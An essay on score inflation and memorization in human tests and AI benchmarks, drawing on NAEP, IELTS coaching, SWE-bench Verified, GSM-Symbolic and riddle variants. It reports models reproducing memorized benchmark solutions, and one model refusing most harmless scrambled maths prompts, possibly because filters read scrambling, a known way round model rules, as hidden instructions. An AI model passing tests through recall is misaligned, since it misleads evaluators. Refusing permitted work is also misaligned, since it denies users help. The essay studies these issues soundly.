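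Test scores in Texas rose so fast in the 1990s that people called the rise the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's fourth-graders in 1994 and 1998. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the state reading test and 0.13 on NAEP, a national test, so their NAEP gain was about 0.4 times their state gain. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

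NAEP reading scores were rising across the country, and in Texas only white fourth-graders improved by more than the national average. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national increase. Their gains on the state test were much larger, though Klein and colleagues had to compare slightly different years.

The typical difference between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP has been small in recent years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state scores since 2009 have risen by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. At that rate, the difference would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in ten years. Coaching and cheating could explain it, but so could differences in what the tests cover.

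A ratio for one state over two years would mean little. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and reardon and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in its two-year trends is noise. A state's own test may exaggerate progress, but it includes nearly every pupil, so once researchers correct for the exaggeration, it can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP itself.

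Changes in who takes part can also distort scores on an audit test. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score for fourth-graders rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but Lauress Wise notes that the share of pupils excluded from the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. The added exclusions could explain some of the gain. To explain all of it, the additional excluded pupils would have had to score more than 100 points below the others.

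### Weak stakes, cheating and different content

Even fierce critics of this research agree that score inflation exists, though they disagree about the cause. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, in Nonpartisan Education Review, calls inflation real and common.

*The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) traces the dispute to John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in the 1980s that every state using national commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. Phelps blames cheating and lax security for these results, saying that the tests had no stakes and that schools could reuse the same papers year after year. He sees no score inflation on the SAT and professional licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security.

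He also objects that the 1991 study's tests were high-stakes only under a very loose definition. If he is right, the study is weaker evidence about what causes inflation, but the gap between the two tests still needs an explanation. Kentucky's tests were high-stakes by any normal definition, since they carried bonuses for teachers and threats of intervention.

Cheating explains some high scores. Phelps notes that cheating went on in Atlanta for ten years before anyone in a position of responsibility tried to stop it. Pupils whose teachers have leaked the questions may do well on one test and poorly on another. To check for this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, which had different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's own testing. The median scores on the two forms differed by no more than one month of schooling. If the pupils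 had only learned the answers to particular questions, they should have done much worse on the parallel form. But taking a similar test a few weeks earlier may have helped them a little and hidden a small drop.

The parallel form also helps to answer Phelps's objection that pupils don't try hard on audit tests. Pupils did about as well on the parallel form as on the official test, even though it didn't count towards anything. Low effort is even less of a problem for measuring gains. As Klein and colleagues note, effort on NAEP should be fairly constant, so low effort would lower the scores in both years without much effect on the difference.

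The complaint that audit tests cover different material is stronger. The Nonpartisan Education Review says that studies by Koretz and his collaborators do not control for test content. NAEP is not tied to any one state's standards, so a small gain there may partly reflect topics that the state had not asked its schools to teach. The 1991 study is less open to this criticism because it used the district's former test and another that the researchers wrote to match the content of the new one. The study covers only one grade in one district, but its evidence of inflation in mathematics is therefore stronger than that small scale suggests.

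### Audit questions inside the main exam

In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin suggested putting audit questions into the main exam, which could avoid some of the problems of a separate audit test. These questions cover the same material as the others but ask about it in ways that teachers haven't learned to expect. For example, if an exam always asks for the area of a rectangle with the length and breadth marked, an audit question might give the perimeter and one side instead. Pupils answer both kinds of question at the same sitting, and if they don't know which are which, they have no reason to try less hard on the audit questions.

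Koretz and Béguin call this a self-monitoring assessment. Audit questions may be harder than the regular ones, so a tester has to find out how large the score gap would be without coaching, or compare groups that have had different amounts of coaching.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had narrowly missed the "proficient" mark the year before. Earlier research had linked both to test preparation, and schools have a reason to coach pupils who need only a few more marks. Many results were as expected, even though the conditions made inflation hard to detect, but others showed no effect. The paper recommends more research into how to design audit questions.

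An audit question also has a limited life. Once teachers have seen it and started to practise it, it becomes an ordinary question.

### Four weeks of coaching in Shanghai

If coaching inflates scores, it should be possible to show that coaching alone can raise them. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article, asks for this evidence. State test results cannot provide it, because they also reflect changes in teaching, staff and pupils.

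Trenkic and Hu tested 89 Chinese speakers in Shanghai on IELTS and other measures of English, then tested them again four weeks later. Between the tests, 45 of them took an IELTS course with 18 hours on each of the exam's four parts. These students worked through past papers, learned where in a text to look for an answer, and memorized paragraphs to adapt to different topics. The other 44 did no test preparation.

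| Average score, before and after | Coached | Not coached |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS (9 bands) | 5.66, 6.26 | 5.93, 6.02 |
| Oxford placement test (out of 120) | 51.3, 53.0 | 51.7, 53.6 |
| Vocabulary (out of 60) | 33.3, 33.0 | 33.5, 34.5 |
| Sentence comprehension (out of 100) | 73.7, 73.8 | 76.9, 77.6 |

The overall IELTS score rose for 36 of the 45 coached students and fell for none. Coaching added about half a band, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, relative to the other group. That can matter to an applicant, because many universities ask for 6.5 or 7.0. On the Oxford test, the coached group improved very slightly less than the other group, so the carry-over ratio was about zero.

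That ratio is very uncertain because there were so few students and the Oxford test was not very consistent, with a correlation of only 0.61 between the two sittings. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that coaching could have raised Oxford scores by as much as five points without the study detecting it. A gain that large would put the ratio at a little over half. The results suggest that much of the IELTS gain did not carry over, but some of it may have.

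The Oxford test covers only listening and reading, so it might miss a real improvement in speaking or writing. But the coached students' largest IELTS gains were in listening and reading, at more than 0.7 of a band each. Trenkic and Hu also doubt that anyone could improve much at academic English without improving at general English, though they suggest that future studies use another academic exam, such as TOEFL, as an audit test.

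The students were not randomly assigned. The coached students had chosen to take the course, and they invited friends to form the comparison group. The coached students also started about a quarter of a band lower, which may have left them more room to improve. Removing one coached student who started at 2.0 and gained 2.5 bands did not change the results.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the inflated scores. Trenkic and Hu used retired IELTS papers that the school had not taught from, although students could have found them in published books. Lax security may inflate scores, as Phelps argues, but it doesn't seem necessary for inflation to occur.

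The problem probably extends beyond one school. Hu and Trenkic had previously studied 153 Chinese students at university in the United Kingdom, who had taken a variety of courses. Among students with the same IELTS score, those who had taken a preparation course did worse on other English tests.

### How common are large coaching gains?

Most coaching probably has a smaller effect than 72 hours of intensive lessons in Shanghai. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023) followed 120,384 American students who took the SAT or its preliminary version, the PSAT, in each of their last four years of school. Little depends on the PSAT in ninth and tenth grade, so few families are likely to pay for coaching that early. If later coaching had large effects, scores should rise unusually fast between tenth and twelfth grade, especially among students from richer families.

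Improvements were similar in the earlier and later periods. Only 3.4% of students of high socioeconomic status and 1.1% of those of low status improved more than expected. College Board, which runs the SAT, funded the study and has an interest in showing that families cannot buy higher scores. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that richer students routinely get very effective coaching.

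The study did not separate coached students from uncoached ones, so it cannot show how much coaching helped those who had it. Small gains among many students would also be hard to detect. Without an audit test, the researchers could not tell whether students with unusually large gains had learned more or only become better at the SAT. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a student with a high score has been heavily coached.

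### New benchmarks as audit tests for models

Training a language model on a benchmark's questions, or on many similar ones, is something like coaching. An audit test for the model is a new benchmark, written after the model's training, that matches the old one in content and difficulty.

One example is GSM1k, which researchers at the company Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new sentence pairs are another example.

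These comparisons give a gap between two scores, like the gap between the district's old and new tests in 1990. Calculating a carry-over ratio would also require scores on both benchmarks from before the relevant training, which developers seldom publish.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, shows how a test can lose its value. Each problem comes from a real bug in one of 12 public software projects. A model is given a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

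OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that faulty tests and contamination had made such improvements hard to interpret.

Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for changes the description had not requested. If none of these 82 problems can be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it is 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* previously estimated that 5%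 to 10% of the benchmark's problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI looked for contamination by having one model question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questioning model could rephrase its questions across 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. Such answers show that a model was trained on the material, but not that it relied on its memory when solving the problem.

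More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in a particular later version of the software. Recalling this made its answer more likely to pass, but it is not evidence that the model could have worked out the repair.

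OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it and no model that reproduced a complete repair word for word. But a lower score on the new benchmark would not measure inflation on the old one, because the new problems might be harder. Koretz and colleagues checked for this by giving their test in districts that had not prepared for the test it was meant to match. For AI, a tester could run both benchmarks on models trained before the old one was published. If those models scored equally well on both, but newer models scored much higher on the old benchmark than on the new one, inflation would be the likely reason.

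A new benchmark, unlike a commercial school test, can lose its value as an audit test as soon as someone publishes its questions and answers. OpenAI therefore recommends questions that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. A private test stays useful longer, but outsiders can't check as easily whether its questions are fair.

### Giving every model the same preparation

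Even when no model has seen the test questions, one may have been trained on the format far more than another. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed correcting for this by fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions before testing it. When they did so, newer models lost most of their advantage over older ones trained with a similar amount of computation, so much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for that kind of test.

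This is like sending everyone on the same IELTS course before comparing their scores. It is fairer than comparing coached candidates with uncoached ones, but everyone's score may now exaggerate their English, and some will have gained more from the course than others. The ranking will be most useful to someone who plans to give the chosen model similar training anyway.

Outsiders also need a way to fine-tune each model, which many companies restrict or do not offer. A model that has memorized the test questions will keep that advantage after all the models have had the same practice, so the final test still needs new questions.

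## Does failing a changed question show that the original answer was memorized?

Writing a new test takes time, and its questions may be harder than the old ones. A quicker method is to change a question that a person or model has answered correctly and ask it again. A wrong answer to the changed question sometimes means that the first answer came from memory. But a change can also make a question harder or more confusing, and people with real skill often stumble when a familiar task changes.

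### Changing the wording or the answer

The answer to "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left?" is 26.

A surface change alters a problem's wording but keeps its answer. The baker might become a florist who ties 3 bunches of 12 tulips, and the question might ask how many tulips are still fresh after 10 of them wilt. A pupil who understands the original should answer 26 again, while one who has only memorized the baker problem may have no answer.

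A change in meaning alters the answer, often with only a few new words. If the baker sells "10 rolls from each tray", 6 rolls are left. A pupil who works it out says 6, while one who recognizes the baker and recalls the original answer says 26.

Repeating the old answer is stronger evidence of memory than a lower score, because pupils who miscalculate can give many different wrong answers. Suppose pupils who work out the changed problem get it wrong a fifth of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten numbers, including the old answer, 26. They will say 26 only 2% of the time. If pupils who rely on memory always say 26, they are five times as likely as the others to give a wrong answer, but 50 times as likely to say 26.

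The ratio of 50 is too high if pupils misread the question. A pupil who overlooks "from each tray" will calculate 36 − 10 and get 26. If half of the mistakes come from this misreading, the ratio drops to about ten.

A pupil can also give the old answer by applying a template. If he always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third, he will say 26 whether the baker sells 10 rolls in total or 10 from each tray. Changing only the numbers won't reveal this. If the baker fills 4 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 20, he will still get the right answer, 40, without following the story.

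A tester can separate these pupils by changing the numbers and the story together. If the baker fills 4 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 5 from each tray, a pupil who understands the problem says 40, one who applies the template says 55, and one who recalls the old answer says 26. A tester who only marks answers right or wrong couldn't tell the last two apart.

### Skilled people who fail changed tasks

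Children who sell goods in Indian markets do a lot of mental arithmetic. If a customer buys 1.4 kilograms of onions at 40 rupees a kilogram and pays with a 100-rupee note, the child has to work out that the change is 44 rupees. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all handled complex calculations well at work, and they could also solve made-up market problems. But they struggled with equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form used in schools. The researchers found that memorization did not explain the children's success in the market.

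Pupils from nearby schools who had never worked in a market did better than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The pupils used slow written methods and could not combine different operations.

Both the working children and the pupils had a real skill that they could not use in an unfamiliar setting. A tester who gave the working children only the school problems might conclude that they had memorized their prices, and one who gave the pupils only the market problem might conclude the same about their sums. So failure to transfer a skill is weak evidence of verbatim recall, although it does show that the skill is narrower than understanding in the sense used here.

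Experts can also lose more than beginners when a task changes. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, and others were deeper, such as letting the player of the lowest card, instead of the winner, start the next round. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the deep changes hurt experts more than novices, while the superficial changes hurt novices more. Yet the experts still played the altered game better than the novices, so ranking the groups only by the size of the drop would have wrongly put the novices ahead.

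Bilalić and colleagues don't think the experiment shows that experts are inflexible. They argue that changing the rules creates a new game, in which a bridge expert is not an expert. The same objection holds for any test that changes a task so much that the old skill no longer applies.

Even a person who repeats an old solution may be able to find a new one. In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jugs. In one problem, they had to get 100 units using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3, which they could do by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems that all worked this way, Luchins asked for 25 units from jugs of 28, 76 and 3, which required a simpler method. Of the people who had done the first five problems, 64% failed, compared with 5% of those who had skipped them. Almost everyone was capable of solving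 the last problem, but a few minutes of practice with the old method kept most of the first group from finding the answer.

Chess players have the same difficulty. In a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Bilalić and colleagues describe, six players saw positions with both a familiar winning solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better solution 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. Six similar players saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and found the better one 69% of the time. In Bilalić and colleagues' own experiments, the presence of a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, though the strongest players were the least affected.

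Most tests of AI models lack a control like Saariluoma's second group. A puzzle that resembles a famous one may prompt a model to give the famous puzzle's answer, as the familiar chess position did for the players. If a tester gives the changed puzzle new characters and a new setting and the model then solves it, the model already had the ability, and its memory of the famous version interfered.

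### GSM-Symbolic and the size of the numbers

The best-known test of this kind for language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling the blanks in 50 ways gave 5,000 new problems. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and they concluded that language models lacked genuine logical reasoning. In a separate test, adding one clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut some scores by up to 65%.

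Changing the names in a problem is a surface change. Changing the numbers alters the answer but not the steps, so a model could still pass by applying a template. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the model relied on something more rigid than a template, or that it had trouble with the arithmetic.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights and small by current standards. They objected that the 5,000 problems are not statistically independent, because the 50 versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together. The comparison therefore depends on 100 problems, each with a single original version.

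They used a mixed model, a type of statistical analysis for results that come in groups. In its fuller form it is:

Correct ~ Variant + number size + (1|question)

In the formula, the chance of a correct answer depends on three things. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. "Number size" measures how large the numbers in the problem are. The last term gives each of the 100 questions its own level of difficulty, so the analysis compares each new version with its own original. To see how far the results depended on the choice of questions, the researchers drew 2,000 random samples of the questions and repeated the analysis on each.

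The first analysis left out number size, and the drop in score was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. About one model in 20 should pass that threshold by chance. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Scores fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all 20. A test with 100 originals is too small to detect a drop of that size reliably in one model, so a real drop could go undetected. But the models all answered the same questions, so if the originals were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse on the new versions even if none had memorized anything.

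The original questions seem to have been easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". Where the two sets differed most, the share of numbers below a given size was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions.

To measure number size, they added the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The baker's 3, 12 and 10 give about 2.6. If the baker had 30 trays of 120 rolls and sold 100, the total would be about 5.6, because making a number ten times as large adds 1 to its logarithm. Larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four of the eight models with a significant drop. Once the analysis allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. For those four, the evidence is weak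 that the new versions were harder for any reason other than their numbers.

They then asked the eight models to answer in other formats. The results for phi-2 are the most informative.

| How phi-2 had to answer | Originals correct (%) | New versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original step-by-step format | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Steps in different wording | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Sections for the given facts, the goal and the solution | 63.0 | 46.0 |
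| Short Python program | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| Python program with the same sections | 66.0 | 63.8 |

When phi-2 wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, the drop disappeared. The model could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, and erred mainly in calculating. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was largely intact and its arithmetic was poor.

Memory may still have helped phi-2 with the originals. In the sectioned format, it got 63% of them right, against 46% of the new versions, and the gap remained significant after the correction for number size. That is odd if phi-2 was so bad at arithmetic. It may have known how to solve both sets but also remembered some of the results in the originals. An analysis of only right and wrong answers cannot confirm this, but counting how often phi-2 gave the original's answer to a new version would have helped.

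Długosz and colleagues could explain the drop in two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, only by patterns learned in training. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in any of the four new formats. This might be because the familiar format had triggered recall of the originals, or only because these models were sensitive to format.

A more recent study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), tested stronger models on the same 100 problems. Golsefid had a model rewrite the problems and used automatic checks to reject versions that changed the meaning. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.0% of the originals right and 96.5% of the paraphrases, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily reworded problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94.3% and 91.7%. Neither model seems to have depended much on the exact wording.

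Golsefid also made versions with no correct numerical answer. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the four models pointed this out or declined to answer 92% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence against simple recall, because a model that had memorized the original answer could have given it anyway.

When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. The small phi4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. Failing to object is a serious weakness, but it is little evidence of memorization, because a pupil who expects every school problem to have an answer might do the same.

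### Old answers to changed riddles

Models have more trouble when a change to a famous puzzle alters its meaning. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles, changing details so that the usual answer no longer applied. They report that leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variations OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%. All the commercial models date from May 2025 or earlier.

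In one of the originals, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and starts walking along the edge. The chance that two of them collide is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, two of the eight possibilities. In the variation, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and the chance of a collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

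One of the models wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so this is a less clear case of an old answer than it looks. The model had detected the new wording and interpreted it as an apparent mistake by a writer who meant the old puzzle. That is a sensible reading, since nobody can pick at random from a single option, and plenty of people would read it the same way.

A riddle about a condemned man gives clearer evidence of memorization. In the changed version, he must choose between a room full of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. One model recommended the lions, saying that after three days they would be dead or too weak to attack. That reason makes sense only for the traditional riddle, in which the lions haven't eaten for three years, so the model repeated the old explanation along with the old answer.

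Some of the answers that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count as correct are disputable. In one variation, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur or using a bridge, and the question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. A person who says the river is frozen may be remembering the original riddle, or may think bald dogs are rare.

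Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that models do much worse than people on the variations, but they report scores only for models. They also say that models fail mainly because they repeat old solutions. However, their error categories describe faulty steps, such as unsupported assumptions and conclusions drawn from too little evidence, and none covers answers that belong to the original puzzle. The study shows that models sometimes repeat old answers to famous riddles, but not how often.

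Their results also suggest that the tendency is partly avoidable. Prompting models to read the problem twice and not to use memorized solutions raised the scores of the five open models by 5 to 10 points. The model o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Like Luchins's volunteers, some models could solve the changed problem but didn't do so by default.

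### Rewording exam questions

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of its questions have been online for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions. One was a paraphrase. The other described people and things indirectly, as a question might say "the general who lost at Waterloo" instead of "Napoleon". Both versions changed only the wording, so the correct answer should have stayed the same.

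Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy and Karmakar take the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording, but the individual results are much less consistent than the averages.

| Correct answers (%) | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
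| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. It may have phrased the questions in a way that suited it, or made some of them clearer. If GPT-4o misunderstood a question, its paraphrase may have changed the correct answer, and a model that understood the new version would then be marked wrong. Reddy and Karmakar describe no human check of the rewritten questions.

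DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which is hard to believe of a strong reasoning model. In another of the paper's experiments, R1 scored zero on two tests that required an exact match, where the other models scored between 13% and 62%. A fault in how the researchers' program read R1's answers could explain all three scores. The paper also gives two averages for the original questions, 61.5% in its table of models and 66.0% in its table of subjects, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

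The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics. Reddy and Karmakar link this to contamination, because a web search had found many MMLU questions online. But the search found the most matches in science and mathematics, and the drop for mathematics was only 5.1 points. Law and ethics are also subjects where a small change in wording can change the right answer. For example, "he took the bag" and "he stole the bag" might pass as paraphrases in conversation, but not in a criminal law exam.

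Llama's and Qwen's scores fell by about 14 points on the paraphrased questions, a drop large enough to take seriously. The models may have done better on the original questions because they had seen that wording before, but poor paraphrases would explain the drop equally well. A few people answering both sets of questions could have shown which explanation was right.

### When a model refuses to answer

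Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used much stranger surface changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. In some versions, the letters of every word run backwards. In others, the letters of two problems alternate, or the text winds up and down the columns of a grid. The model receives the rule for undoing the change and has to restore the problem before solving it, except in the mildest version, which only adds pairs of "not".

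Averaged over the 13 changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. The researchers found that Claude had refused to process most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. These figures alone therefore don't show that Claude memorized the competition while GPT-5.4 understood it.

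Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, a common way around a model's rules, but they didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could solve the problem or had memorized the answer.

Some open models did try and still failed. Nemotron-7B lost 53% on average and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. The main obstacle was probably restoring the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit, so a model could fail by using up that limit on decoding.

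A high score on this benchmark isn't strong evidence against memorization either. The model is instructed to reconstruct the original problem first, and it could then recall the answer from the familiar wording, as it might have with the ordinary version. GPT-5.4's small drop in score mostly shows that it is good at unscrambling text.

A better comparison would scramble new competition problems in the same ways. A model could not have memorized these, so if it lost about as much accuracy on them as on the old ones, decoding would explain the loss.

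### Models that remember and can also work it out

Looking directly for memorization avoids some of these problems. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 security challenges. In each, the model receives a compiled program and has to find a string hidden in it, called a flag. Many flags and their solutions are online.

The researchers first gave the models only the description of a challenge, without the program, and asked for the flag. The models recalled some flags from picoCTF, a popular student competition, but very few from a second collection, NYU-CTF. A flag is an arbitrary string, so a model that produces one without seeing the program has almost certainly memorized it. The researchers then renamed or paraphrased the challenges, provided the programs and let the models try again. The models solved most of the challenges they had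 solved before. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that memorization and genuine analysis coexist.

The second step is weaker than the first, because a model might recognize a renamed challenge from the program itself and still recall the flag. Changing the flag inside the program would make this a meaning change. A model that analyzed the program would find the new flag, while one that relied on memory would submit the old one. An arithmetic slip or a careless reading would not produce the old flag, so even one such answer would be very strong evidence of memorization.

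### How to run a fair test

The changed questions need to be as difficult as the originals. Matching the size of the numbers would have improved GSM-Symbolic, but a tester can't anticipate every difference. A developer could avoid the problem by writing two versions of each question and tossing a coin to decide which one goes into a model's training data. Only chance could then make one set harder on average, so a higher score on the versions the model had seen would have to come from having seen them.

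The test also needs many separate questions. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions right only in their original form and 5% right only in their changed form, so its score falls by 5 points. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that fall is about 7.5 points, so the tester cannot distinguish it from no change. A four-in-five chance of detecting the fall would require about 460 questions. Writing 50 versions of each question, as in GSM-Symbolic, only partly makes up for having too few questions, because the number of originals stays the same.

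Researchers should give people the same changed questions. If people also fail the riddle about the bald dog, the riddle is a poor test of models. Ideally, some would know the original and others would not, like Luchins's two groups. Answers from people who have never seen the original would show how hard the changed question is and how often people misread it, while answers from those who know it would show how far a familiar puzzle misleads people who can solve the new one.

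The tester should record what each wrong answer was and count refusals separately. Suppose a model gets 40 changed questions wrong and gives the old answer to 30 of them. If people who have never seen the originals also make 40 mistakes but give the old answer only four times, misreading can't account for most of the model's 30. If they instead give it 28 times, the questions lead people to the old answer, and the model's mistakes are little evidence of memory.

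## Do correct explanations show understanding?

When a pupil gets a changed question wrong, a tester often can't tell whether she misread it, miscalculated or never understood the original. The obvious next step is to ask her to explain her answer. But people can recite a correct explanation without knowing how to use it, and they can explain a wrong rule with complete confidence. So an explanation doesn't prove understanding, even though it seems harder to give without understanding than an answer alone.

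### A good pupil with wrong rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old American boy who seemed to be doing very well in mathematics. In the IPI (Individually Prescribed Instruction) course, pupils worked alone through printed exercises and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils.

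Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny wrote 1.2. He converted fractions by adding the top and bottom numbers and then deciding where to put the decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5. Benny knew that this method also turned both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5, and he accepted that.

His mistake in adding decimals was harder to detect. Like the boy Skemp tried to help with division, he was using a rule where it didn't apply. He gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had between them, which is the rule for multiplying decimals, so .3 + .4 became .07 instead of .7. He could have got full marks on a test of multiplying decimals.

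Erlwanger discovered the rule by asking Benny how he decided where to put the point. Benny replied that there were two points, so the answer needed two digits after the decimal, and that .44 + .44 would need four. On its own, .07 could have been a slip, but the explanation showed that it came from a rule, which a tester could use to predict other mistakes. For example, the rule gives 7.41 for 7.48 − 7, which was Benny's answer. His explanation was mathematically wrong, but it accurately described how he worked, so it was more useful to Erlwanger than a textbook definition of a decimal would have been.

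The marking had helped hide the problem. The answer key listed only one form of each answer, so if Benny wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the teacher's aide marked him wrong. He knew the two were equal, and came to believe his other rejected answers were also correct but in a different form. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

Erlwanger visited Benny twice a week for eight weeks and spent much of that time on remedial work. Five weeks later, Benny could convert 29/10 and 8/100 correctly, but he still said that .3 + .4 was .07. He also said that 3/10 + 4/10 was seven tenths, and saw no conflict because one sum had decimals and the other did not. But measuring things bothered him, because he knew that his height and his friend's, 157.5 and 145.5 centimetres, added up to 303, and his rule gave 30.30.

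### Physics students and follow-up questions

Benny was one boy, but Kim and Pak (2002) found a similar split among physics students in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*. The students estimated that they had each solved 300 to 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. They had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but many still had well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. Students who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

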